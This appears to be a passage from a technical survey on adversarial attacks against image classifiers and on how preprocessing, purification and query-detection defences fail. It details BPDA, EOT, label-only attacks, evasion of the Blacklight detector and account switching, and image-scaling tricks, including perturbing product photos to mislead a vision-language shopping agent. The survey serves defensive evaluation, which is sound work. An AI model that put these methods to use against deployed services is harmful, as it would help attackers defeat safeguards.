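where *g* is the rounding. The image (0.45, 0.52) rounds to (0, 1) and scores −1. With a budget of 0.1, PGD computes a gradient of zero for both values and returns the original image, so a researcher would count the image as robust. But (0.51, 0.46) is also within the budget. It rounds to (1, 0), scores 2 and gets the other label. PGD missed it for lack of a direction to follow, and a different attack can still find it.

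*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls gradients obfuscated when a defence makes them of little use for finding adversarial inputs, and it identifies three causes. Rounding and other operations without a useful derivative shatter the gradient, leaving it missing or incorrect. Random transformations make the gradient vary from one run to the next. Defences that run a network many times in a row can make the gradient shrink to almost zero or grow without limit.

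They also list signs that a test suffers from the problem:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- A much larger budget does not increase the success rate.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.

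A test can show none of these signs and still be too weak, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge.

### BPDA: the real transformation forwards, a substitute backwards

Athalye and colleagues' remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Most preprocessing defences return an image that looks much like the one they received, so *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*. The attacker can then pretend, for the gradient only, that the preprocessing does nothing:

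1. Apply the real preprocessing to the current image.
2. Run the network on the result and measure how close it is to a wrong answer.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the preprocessed image.
4. Use that gradient to move the original, unprocessed image a small step.
5. Return to the budget and the valid range, as in PGD, and repeat.

In the two-pixel example, step 3 gives the gradient (2, −1). Moving each value by 0.03 in that direction takes the image from (0.45, 0.52) to (0.48, 0.49), which rounds to (0, 0) and scores 0. A second move of the same size reaches (0.51, 0.46), which rounds to (1, 0), and the label changes. The gradient was wrong for the rounding function at every point, but following it still changed the label.

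The attacker has to keep the real preprocessing in step 1. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another. Because BPDA's gradient is only approximate, it often needs more iterations than an attack with the true gradient.

For some transformations, the attacker needs a substitute other than a function that leaves the input unchanged. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. The attacker uses the real encoding in the forward pass and replaces its sudden jumps with gradual ramps in the backward pass.

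### EOT: averaging over a random defence

If the service transforms each image at random, a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) makes the attacker's objective the average over all draws *t* from the defence's distribution *T*. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[*f*(*t*(*x*))] = E[∇ *f*(*t*(*x*))].

The attacker draws a few random transformations, computes the gradient through each, steps along the average gradient, and draws new transformations for the next step. The random error of the average falls with the square root of the number of draws, so eight draws leave about 35% of the error of a single draw, and 128 leave about 9%. When a transformation is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA for each draw and averages the results.

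An attacker can defeat the random resizing and padding defence of Xie and colleagues by sampling patterns, without covering them all. The defence enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random side length from 299 to 330 and pads it at a random position to 331, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Xie and colleagues' strongest test attack used a small fixed set of these patterns and left an accuracy of 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled new patterns at each step of their attack and reduced the accuracy to 0.0% with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

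### Feature squeezing and other detectors

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed feature squeezing, the detection method mentioned earlier. It compares the model's output for an upload with its outputs for copies that have fewer colour levels or have been smoothed. The method detected most of the standard attacks they tried, but those attacks did not take the detector into account.

In *Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested attacks that targeted the whole system. An attack on feature squeezing has to push the outputs for the raw image and the squeezed copies towards the same wrong label. If both outputs give that label a probability of 0.99, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.01 in each, so the total difference between the outputs is at most 0.02. A detector that rejects such small differences would also reject many unaltered photographs. He and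 colleagues found adversarial examples with small perturbations for feature squeezing and for the other combined defences they tested. Athalye and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten of the published detectors they examined by changing the attack's objective. Each detector relied on a property that adversarial examples were supposed to have, but the property came from the particular attacks its developers had used. An attacker who adds the detector's score to the objective can produce adversarial images without that property.

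### The input transformations of Guo et al.

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations on ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, and two methods of their own. Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. With the strongest of these, a ResNet-50 kept more than 60% accuracy under attack. Guo and colleagues did not manage a white-box attack and attributed much of the robustness to randomness that the attacker could not predict.

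Athalye and colleagues first reproduced these results with a different network, InceptionV3, which is 78.0% accurate when not under attack. They then used EOT against random cropping, BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and a combination of the two against the remaining methods. On 1,000 random images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target, the attack succeeded every time, and accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0%.

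This took the smallest perturbation that Guo and colleagues had considered, with 1% of the Euclidean length of the image. The paper's text gives this as a root mean square change of 0.05 per value, but its summary table gives 0.005. The table is probably right, because 1% of a typical pixel value of about 0.5 is 0.005, or 1.3 levels. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that quilting might work better against an attacker who does not know exactly how the service performs it.

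### Nine defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

The transformations by Guo and colleagues were among nine methods from a single conference that Athalye and colleagues tested.

| Method | Images | How the attack dealt with it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA with ramps | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 0% |
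| Random pruning inside the network | CIFAR-10 | average of ten gradients | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | high-confidence examples | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | BPDA | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ordinary iterative attack | 15% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ordinary iterative attack | 47% |

For most rows, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.031. This limit was 0.015 for cascade adversarial training. For the input transformations and Defense-GAN, the limit was instead a root mean square change of 0.005. Because the limits differ, the figures cannot be used to rank the defences.

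PixelDefend and Defense-GAN each use a generative model trained on ordinary images to replace the upload with a similar but more typical image. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack and described an attack through the whole system as impractical because of vanishing gradients and computing cost. BPDA avoids computing gradients through the generative model. Defense-GAN resisted attack better than the other preprocessing methods, but Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images that its generative model could produce. Even a perfect version of the defence would have left those images unchanged.

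The only two methods that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training, which changes the network, not the input. Adding preprocessing to adversarial training did not help. PixelDefend made an adversarially trained classifier no more robust. A model that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding fell from a reported 80% accuracy under attack to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. Its developers had trained it on examples from a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

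Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with such tests rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the published figure. Existing tools were enough to break these defences, but the developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

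One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked resembles JPEG compression. It describes the image as a sum of wave patterns and keeps only the strongest, to remove attacks that change a few pixels. Its developers had not tested it against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues wrote the compression in a differentiable form and included it in their attack, which needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an earlier attack on a model with no defence.

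Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, compares two outputs, as feature squeezing does. It adds random noise to the image and rejects the image if the model's scores change too much. The attacker picks a clean image of another class and alters the upload until its scores match the clean image's, so that both react similarly to noise. This reduced accuracy to 17% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and averaging over the noise with EOT reduced it to 0%.

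A third case shows how to spot an implausible claim without running any attack. Developers reported nearly 40% accuracy for an ensemble of classifiers when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and with ten classes of equal size, any classifier would then be right only about 10% of the time. An attack with a limit of only 0.031 reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 5%.

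Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A report that a defence "withstood BPDA" is therefore incomplete unless it explains why BPDA is a suitable attack on that defence.

### When rounding could work

Rounding stops a perturbation completely if no pixel value can cross a midpoint between two levels. The handwritten digits in MNIST come close to meeting this condition because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. If the service rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can flip only those that start between 0.2 and 0.8, which lie mainly along the edges of the strokes.

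Pixel values in photographs are spread out, so the average change stays about the same after rounding, as in the earlier 3-bit example. This holds even when rounding leaves only two levels. With a budget of 8, only 8 of the 256 possible values cross the midpoint, but each jumps by 255, so the average change is 7.97. A deep network may react differently to a few large jumps than to many small changes, but BPDA lets the attacker search for the jumps that affect the network most.

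In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested whether rounding pixel values works better when the levels are placed where a dataset's values cluster instead of being spaced evenly. These versions still resisted strong white-box attacks poorly. They also argue on theoretical grounds that rounding is unlikely to work on any but the simplest datasets, because the pixel values would have to form clusters with gaps wider than twice the attacker's perturbation budget, and ordinary photographs have no such gaps.

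A service can apply the same reasoning to a single upload. If every uploaded value is more than *ε* from every midpoint, any original within the budget rounds to the same image, so the attack has no effect. A scan in pure black and white may pass this test. With two levels and a budget of 8, about 9,400 of the 150,528 values in the plant classifier's photograph would lie too close to the midpoint, so the photograph would fail.

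### Twelve preprocessing settings and a costly cloud model

Preprocessing did no better in a test on a different kind of target. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which a small model on a local device answers when its confidence is high and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker tries to lower the small model's confidence, so that the cloud receives more work and honest users wait longer.

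The device sends an image to the cloud when the probabilities of its two best guesses differ by less than 0.72. It sent 46.3% of 1,000 unaltered images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Altering the images using PGD with a budget of 8/255 raised the rate to 99.9%. In a simulation where half the requests came from attackers, the 99th-percentile delay for honest users' cloud requests rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. This tenfold increase depends on the cloud server already being close to capacity.

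Gu and colleagues then tested twelve settings for preprocessing the small model's input: three JPEG qualities, three bit depths, three strengths of random noise, a median filter, random resizing with padding, and a combination of bit-depth reduction and median filtering modelled on feature squeezing. Against an attack that did not account for the preprocessing, JPEG at quality 50 worked best, lowering the share of images sent to the cloud to 85.6%. Random resizing and feature squeezing lowered it to between 91% and 93%. Adaptive attacks, which used EOT for the random settings and BPDA for the others, brought the share back to at least 99.8% for all twelve settings.

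Without preprocessing, a budget of 0.5/255 was already enough to send practically every image to the cloud, so the experiment's budget of 8/255 was sixteen times what the attacker needed. The experiment therefore cannot show whether compression raises the smallest budget that works. Making a model unsure is also easier than making it choose a particular wrong label, so the results of Athalye and colleagues are better evidence about attacks on the label.

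The preprocessing harmed honest users even without an attack. It lowered the small model's accuracy, originally 73.1%, by up to 6.1 percentage points. It also made the model less confident, which raised the share of unaltered images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 percentage points. That increased cloud work from honest traffic by about 16%, which worsened the system's problem of too much cloud work.

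Gu and colleagues propose limiting cloud work with a quota for each client and priority for clients who have logged in. Neither measure depends on recognising a perturbation. The strictest version kept delays short during a flood of requests from many false identities, but it refused 52.1% of the cloud requests from honest users who had not logged in. The small model answered those requests instead, less accurately.

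### Stronger purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. As a defence, it adds noise to the upload to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise to recover a clean picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA's simplest substitute assumes the defence leaves the image unchanged, which is nearly true of filters and compression but not of diffusion purifiers, which considerably alter even clean images. BPDA is therefore much less effective against these purifiers.

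The attacker can compute the exact gradient instead, but this takes a lot of memory because the gradient has to pass through every denoising step. The original tests of DiffPure, the best-known of these defences, used an approximation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned that approach because its accuracy depended on a numerical solver. With exact gradients, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) measured a robust accuracy of 55.96% for DiffPure instead of the claimed 70.64%, and 40.97% instead of 90.10% for GDMP, a related defence. *ADBM* (2024) measured 42% to 49% for a faster version of DiffPure, depending on how much noise the defence added. More noise increased robustness but reduced accuracy on clean images from 92.38% to 87.89%.

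*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a further drop, from 45.83% to 16.8%, when researchers controlled the randomness. The drop measures how much of the protection comes from chance, but it overstates what a real attacker could do if the service keeps its random draws secret.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in earlier implementations of the exact gradient. In one, a rounding difference made the backward calculation run the model at slightly different time steps from the forward one. They corrected the errors and attacked 256 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. Because purification is random, they purified each image ten times and counted the results in two ways.

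| Defence | Gradient used by the attack | Correct in all ten purifications | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | exact | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The stricter count applies if an attacker can upload the same image repeatedly until one purification fails. A service that purifies ten copies and takes a vote gets the higher accuracy but uses ten times as much computation. Testing DiffPure with BPDA alone would have overstated its accuracy under voting by 33 percentage points.

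Kassis and colleagues also tested MimicDiffusion, whose developers had reported 92.67% accuracy under adaptive attack. The developers' software had not computed the gradients through which the upload influences the result. With those gradients included, accuracy was 2.73% by the strict count and 25.78% by majority vote, with 128 purifications. A different attack, which makes smooth changes across many pixels, reduced the accuracy of DiffPure and GDMP to between 0% and 3.13% even with voting. That attack uses a measure of visual similarity instead of a limit on the change to each pixel value, so those figures do not describe robustness at 8/255.

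Papers on newer purifiers report some progress. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 36.87% on ImageNet for its best version and 30.15% for DiffPure under the same kind of attack. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 67.9% on CIFAR-10, but against a 200-step BPDA attack. DiffPure's results differed between BPDA and exact gradients, so it would be wise to wait for an independent test before relying on the *PurSAMERE* figure.

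The most favourable recent result comes from *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested a vision-language model on online shopping. The model saw web pages with five products each and had to pick one. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change that leaves the product recognisable.

| Defence | Correct picks, attacker ignores the defence | Correct picks, adaptive attack |
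|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The stronger purifier lost 5.3 percentage points of accuracy on clean pages. Lin and colleagues call the adaptive figures for the diffusion purifiers upper bounds on robust accuracy, because the attack's gradient has to pass through the denoising model for every part of the altered photo, with fresh random noise at every step. The test also covers only 60 pages, so the 80.8% figure has an uncertainty range of about 71% to 90%. Given DiffPure's history, a stronger attack could well lower that figure.

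An attacker can adapt to a defence without knowing its exact settings. In another test by Lin and colleagues, on photographs containing text, the attacker prepared perturbations to survive a range of JPEG qualities. The model, defended by JPEG compression at quality 20, kept 66.9% accuracy against perturbations prepared for qualities from 60 to 95, but only 57.1% against those prepared for qualities from 10 to 95. Adaptation does not always restore an attack's full effect. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which JPEG at quality 75 cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, and an attack computed through the compression raised it only to 53.3%.

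### Does preprocessing make attacks too expensive?

Defenders can argue that a defence is useful even if it only makes attacks take more effort. Athalye and colleagues reject this as a measure of robustness, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. The defenders' argument is still worth testing for an engineer with a limited budget, since enough extra effort would deter some attackers.

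Adapting an attack to JPEG compression, rounding or filters adds negligible computation. BPDA needs one gradient per step, as PGD does, plus a run of the transformation. In *GateDrain*, both attacks took 40 steps. EOT with eight samples per step takes 320 gradient computations instead of 40. The small model takes 1.30 milliseconds per prediction on its local device, so if a gradient takes three times as long, the 320 computations take about 1.25 seconds per image. The defences also reduce the service's accuracy on legitimate requests.

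Attacking diffusion purification takes much more computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on 64 images that used two A100 processors for two days and left 14.1% worst-case accuracy. At an assumed rental price of 2 dollars per processor-hour, each image takes 1.5 processor-hours and costs about 3 dollars. That price will not stop someone who needs to get a single picture past a filter. Producing 25 new images every second would take 135,000 processors, enough to stop an attacker who needed that rate. But an overload attack can send the same images repeatedly unless the service recognises copies.

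Purification also uses the defender's computing time on every upload. The faster purifier in the shopping test takes 1.05 seconds per draw, and Lin and colleagues combine four draws for each decision, so a page takes about 4 seconds. For photographs with text, they combine 20 draws of 1.41 seconds, or about 28 seconds per image. At 28 seconds per image, a service with 10,000 uploads a day would need about 78 processor-hours daily. An attacker could use the same processor time to prepare 52 images, based on the time per image reported in *Keep It Real*.

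## Experiments with attackers who can only send queries

Attacks that use BPDA or exact gradients require the model's weights and a copy of the preprocessing. Most attackers of a closed service probably have neither. They can upload images and read the outputs, but they have to guess how the service processes the images.

### Attacking without the weights

Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, studied the strictest form of transfer from a substitute model, where the attacker gets no feedback and cannot improve the image. They clipped every image to 0 to 255 and rounded it to whole levels before trying it on other networks, so a range check would have accepted them all. Transfer can be unreliable. In *MissClick*, transferred images hit the attacker's chosen element in at most 8.7% of cases. According to *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), images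 built against several networks at once can fool an unseen one, but developers can defend against them by training on adversarial examples from several fixed models.

A score-based attack uses the scores that the service returns with each label. One such attack, NES, adds random noise *uᵢ* to the image *n* times and computes

*g* = (1/*σn*) Σ *L*(*x* + *σuᵢ*) *uᵢ*,

where *L* measures how close the model is to a wrong answer and *σ* is the strength of the noise. Noise patterns that bring the model closer to an error get more weight, so *g* points roughly along the gradient, and the attacker can continue as in PGD. Square Attack does without a gradient. It changes random squares of the image and keeps each change that helps.

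In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the label the model returns. HopSkipJump starts from an image that the model already labels wrongly and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change back. The attacker then sends noisy copies of this image to find which directions keep the label wrong, takes a step in such a direction, and repeats the process, bringing the image closer to the original each time. Gu and colleagues attacked their two-model system using only its decisions about which images to send to the cloud.

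*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that label-only attacks suit real services, which mostly hide gradients and scores, and that simple defences hamper these attacks less than they hamper others. Later experiments with ordinary preprocessing cast doubt on the claim about defences.

### What unknown preprocessing costs the attacker

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) ran label-only attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 images. They measured the average Euclidean length of the perturbation in the uploaded image, so a smaller number means a stronger attack. The table gives their results for HopSkipJump when any wrong label counts as a success. The last column converts the unaware attacker's result into a root mean square change per value, assuming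 the length covers all three colour channels.

| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker accounts for it | Unaware, in levels per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 2.4 |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Shrinking, 1,024 to 224, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Shrinking, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
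| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

Nearest-neighbour shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side keeps about one pixel in 21. An attacker who doesn't know about the shrinking spreads noise over the whole photograph, so about 95% of the noise never reaches the model. The perturbation is 4.6 times as long as without preprocessing, which matches the ratio of 1,024 to 224. But it is spread over 21 times as many values, so the average change per value stays at 2.4 levels. Cropping or nearest-neighbour shrinking that the attacker doesn't know about therefore barely makes this attack more visible. Rounding to 4 bits and JPEG compression make it more visible, though a change of about 6 levels is still small.

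The paper's headline figure, a sevenfold loss of effectiveness from 3.7 to 28.5, comes from the attack's default settings. Tuning them lowers 28.5 to the 16.5 in the table. In tests with 500 to 50,000 queries on nearest-neighbour shrinking and JPEG, the perturbation stopped getting much smaller after about 10,000 queries, and the unaware attack remained less effective than the aware one throughout.

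An attacker who knows how the service resizes images can shrink the photograph first and attack the small version, which the service's resizing leaves unchanged. The attacker then finds the smallest change to the original photograph that makes it shrink to exactly that attacked image. If the service uses nearest-neighbour resizing, only the pixels it keeps need to change. If each new pixel is the average of four old ones, all four have to change, which explains why bilinear shrinking still hinders an attacker who knows about it.

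Rounding and compression need a different method because their outputs change in steps. Sitawarin and colleagues apply the preprocessing to each noisy copy before sending it, so they know which part of the noise will reach the model. They then trace the estimated gradient back through a smooth approximation of the preprocessing. With 4-bit rounding or JPEG compression, an attacker who knew the preprocessing needed a smaller perturbation than against the model without preprocessing, probably because rounding can enlarge a tiny change that pushes a value across a threshold.

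Attacks recover less fully when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. With QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump, rounding to 4 bits raised the perturbation length from 19.1 to 56.4, and adapting the attack to the rounding reduced it only to 28.8. The abstract's claim that attacks aware of the preprocessing regain their full effect holds for cropping and nearest-neighbour shrinking but is too strong for rounding.

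### How many queries reveal the preprocessing

An attacker can work out the preprocessing by guessing and testing. The method of Sitawarin and colleagues needs only labels and valid 8-bit images:

1. Find two images that differ by one level in one pixel value but get different labels. This takes about 40 queries.
2. Guess the preprocessing, for example bilinear shrinking to 224 pixels.
3. Alter both images in ways that the guessed preprocessing would erase, and upload them.
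4. If both labels stay the same, repeat the test until chance is an unlikely explanation. If a label changes, try another guess.

An attacker can usually detect a wrong guess quickly, because the two images are so close to the boundary between labels that almost any change that reaches the model can alter one image's label.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on models hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, using ten random models per experiment. Identifying a centre crop took 52 queries on average, and identifying a JPEG quality between 50 and 100 took 70. Identifying the resizing took 632 if the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but 49 if the attacker tried the common sizes and methods first. At one query a minute, these searches would take between 49 minutes and about 10.5 hours. The attacker needs to identify the preprocessing only once per service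 and can then attack any number of images, each of which took 5,000 queries in these experiments.

The method works only if the attacker's list includes the real preprocessing. It also relies on the service giving the same answer to the same image. Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a little random noise to the input impeded all the label-only attacks of the time. An attacker can average out the noise, as in EOT, but each extra sample requires another query.

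*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* tested a label-only attack that accounts for both the resizing and the defences against resizing tricks. Most of those defences were ineffective.

### Distorting the scores

A service that has to return scores can make them misleading. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, leave the image and the label unchanged and alter the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next. A score-based attack tries to reduce this margin to zero. Their defence divides the possible margins into intervals of length *τ*. If the true margin lies *r* above the start *b* of its interval, the service reports one of two values:

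*b* + *hτ* + (1 − *h*)*r* or *b* + *hτ* − *hr*.

The formula that applies alternates across narrow bands of *r*. With the settings from the main experiments, *τ* = 6 and *h* = 0.3, the service reports a true margin of 4.0 as 0.6, one of 3.9 as 4.53 and one of 3.75 as 0.675. An attacker whose current image has a true margin of 4.0 therefore rejects the images at 3.9 and 3.75, which are better but have higher reported margins.

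Fu and colleagues tested only Square Attack, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13 levels) and 2,500 queries per image. They varied the attack's rule for accepting a change. The table shows WideResNet-50's accuracy under attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it labels correctly without an attack.

| When the attacker accepts a change | No defence | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the reported margin falls | 1.6% | 72.3% |
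| Also half of the changes that look worse | 36.4% | 64.8% |
| Often if it looks worse, then less and less often | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| Reverses the rule whenever progress stops | 5.9% | 71.9% |

The defence clearly stops the standard attack. Its worst case of 60.9% is only 2.8 percentage points above the 58.1% that the undefended network keeps under the same rule. That rule is a poor attack on any network, so the result is little evidence of what a good adaptive attack would achieve. The gains on the other two networks under this rule are also small, at 4.8 and 3.4 percentage points.

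Fu and colleagues did not test what seems to be a much stronger attack, which is to reverse the formulas. An attacker who knows *τ* and *h* can tell which formula the service used, because within each interval the first always gives a value above *b* + *hτ* and the second never does. If *b* + *hτ* is 1.8, a reported 0.6 is below it, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4.0. A reported 4.53 is above it, so the true margin is (4.53 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.9. With the true margins restored, the standard attack should work as well as it does on the undefended network, where it reduced accuracy to 1.6%. The adaptive evaluation is therefore not convincing unless the service can keep *τ* and *h* secret.

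Fu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a version that picks the formula at random. An attacker can repeat a query until both values appear, and the larger one follows the true margin. They say this takes five queries on average when the formulas are equally likely, but it should be three. Their proof that the standard attack almost always fails applies to this random version, and only to attackers who treat the reported margins as the true ones.

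The defence does nothing against label-only attacks, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. A service whose users don't need scores can simply leave them out.

### Detecting series of similar queries

Score-based and label-only attacks send many nearly identical images, which honest users rarely do. Blacklight, a defence built on this difference, rounds each upload's pixel values coarsely, computes short codes from many segments of the image and keeps 50 of those codes as a fingerprint. It rejects an upload whose fingerprint is too close to an earlier one. Because all accounts share one store of fingerprints, opening new accounts does not help the attacker. Blacklight's developers reported that none of the attacks they tested succeeded, even when the attacker rotated, shifted or zoomed each query to disguise it.

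Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, pointed out that every rejection gives the attacker information. Their method, OARS, first uses queries to find the smallest spacing between images that the service accepts. It then runs a known attack at that spacing and replaces any query that the service rejects. The table shows success rates against Blacklight on 100 images per dataset, with the average number of queries in successful attacks. Without OARS, all six attacks had a 0% success rate.

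| Attack | Answer it needs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | scores | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | label | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | label | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | label | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | label | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

Blacklight still made some attacks harder. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump and QEBA failed half the time and needed tens of thousands of queries when aiming for a particular wrong label. But an attacker who accepts any wrong label can use SurFree, which succeeds in 93% of cases with about 1,000 queries. Feng and colleagues give $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries as the typical price of commercial services, so the attack would cost at most about $1.50.

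After Blacklight's similarity threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.7, every attack tested still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The change also increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images. For a service with 10,000 uploads a day, that means wrongly rejecting 90 photographs instead of 20. Square Attack succeeded 95% of the time against Blacklight combined with PIHA, a similar detector. A service could hide its rejections by returning random labels, but an honest user who uploaded the same photograph twice would then get a wrong answer.

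Another detector, OSD, compares queries only within each account and bans the account when it finds a series of similar queries. Feng and colleagues evaded it by switching accounts, without modifying the attacks. On average, Square Attack needed 2 accounts, SurFree 3 and HopSkipJump 21.

Fu and colleagues mention two detectors from 2025, one based on the provenance of queries and the other on how an attacker updates them. Before relying on either, an engineer should check whether it has been tested against an attack designed to evade it, as Blacklight was with OARS.

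### What limits and monitoring add

Every query in these attacks can be a valid image, so checking each image separately gives no reason to reject it. Rate limits and monitoring apply to the series of queries. Suppose the plant service allows 20 uploads per account per day. An attacker with one account needs two and a half days to identify a common resizing method, about 50 days for the 1,006 queries that SurFree took against Blacklight, and 250 days for an attack with 5,000 queries. With 50 accounts, the 5,000 queries take 5 days. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open accounts, and the same limit protects a service better if each new account requires a verified phone number or a payment.

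Query logs help most when one of the model's possible answers is suspicious. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) considers security systems, such as filters for social media content, that record queries and can throttle or block a user. A label-only attack on such a filter repeatedly submits inputs on both sides of the decision boundary, so the filter will probably block many of them. Few honest users have hundreds of blocked uploads. The plant service's logs lack this signal because no species name is suspicious.

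An adversarial image made on another model can arrive as a single upload from a new account. There is then no series of queries to limit or detect, so stopping the image depends on the model's own resistance. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) calls adversarial training necessary but possibly insufficient against label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump, partly because those attacks take too many steps to include in training. A closed service therefore has reason to use both a hardened model and query limits.

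## Attacks on deployed systems and through cameras

Unlike the query attacks in the previous section, an image-scaling attack does not depend on how the model responds, because it exploits the resizing step that runs before the model. The attacker prepares a large image that shows one thing at full size and another after the service shrinks it. Both versions have permitted dimensions and pixel values from 0 to 255, so they pass every shape and range check.

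### How shrinking can replace a picture

In the plant service, each new pixel replaces roughly 182 old ones, and nearest-neighbour resizing copies only one of them. If the copied pixel is nearly black (20) and the others are light grey (200), the new pixel is 20. A person looking at the photograph sees light grey, since the 182 pixels average 199. An attacker can therefore choose the entire picture that reaches the model by changing only the copied pixels, about one in 182.

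Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to aliasing, a known problem in signal processing. A repeating pattern can be captured reliably only with at least two samples per repetition. With fewer, quite different patterns can produce the same samples. Camera makers and developers of image libraries treat aliasing as an accident that spoils fine textures, but the attacker causes it on purpose.

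Let *σ* be the width of the window of old pixels that a resizing method averages, and *β* the ratio of the old side length to the new one, which is also the distance between neighbouring windows. For a square image, Quiring and colleagues show that the share of pixels the method uses is at most

(*σ*/*β*)².

If the window is narrower than the distance between windows, the pixels in the gaps do not affect the result. They read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0 to find the window widths. The table applies their findings to the plant service, where *β* is 3,024/224 = 13.5.

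| Method | Window in OpenCV and TensorFlow | Largest share of pixels used | Window in Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2.2% | 27 |
| Bicubic | 4 | 8.8% | 54 |
| Area | 13.5 | 100% | 13.5 |

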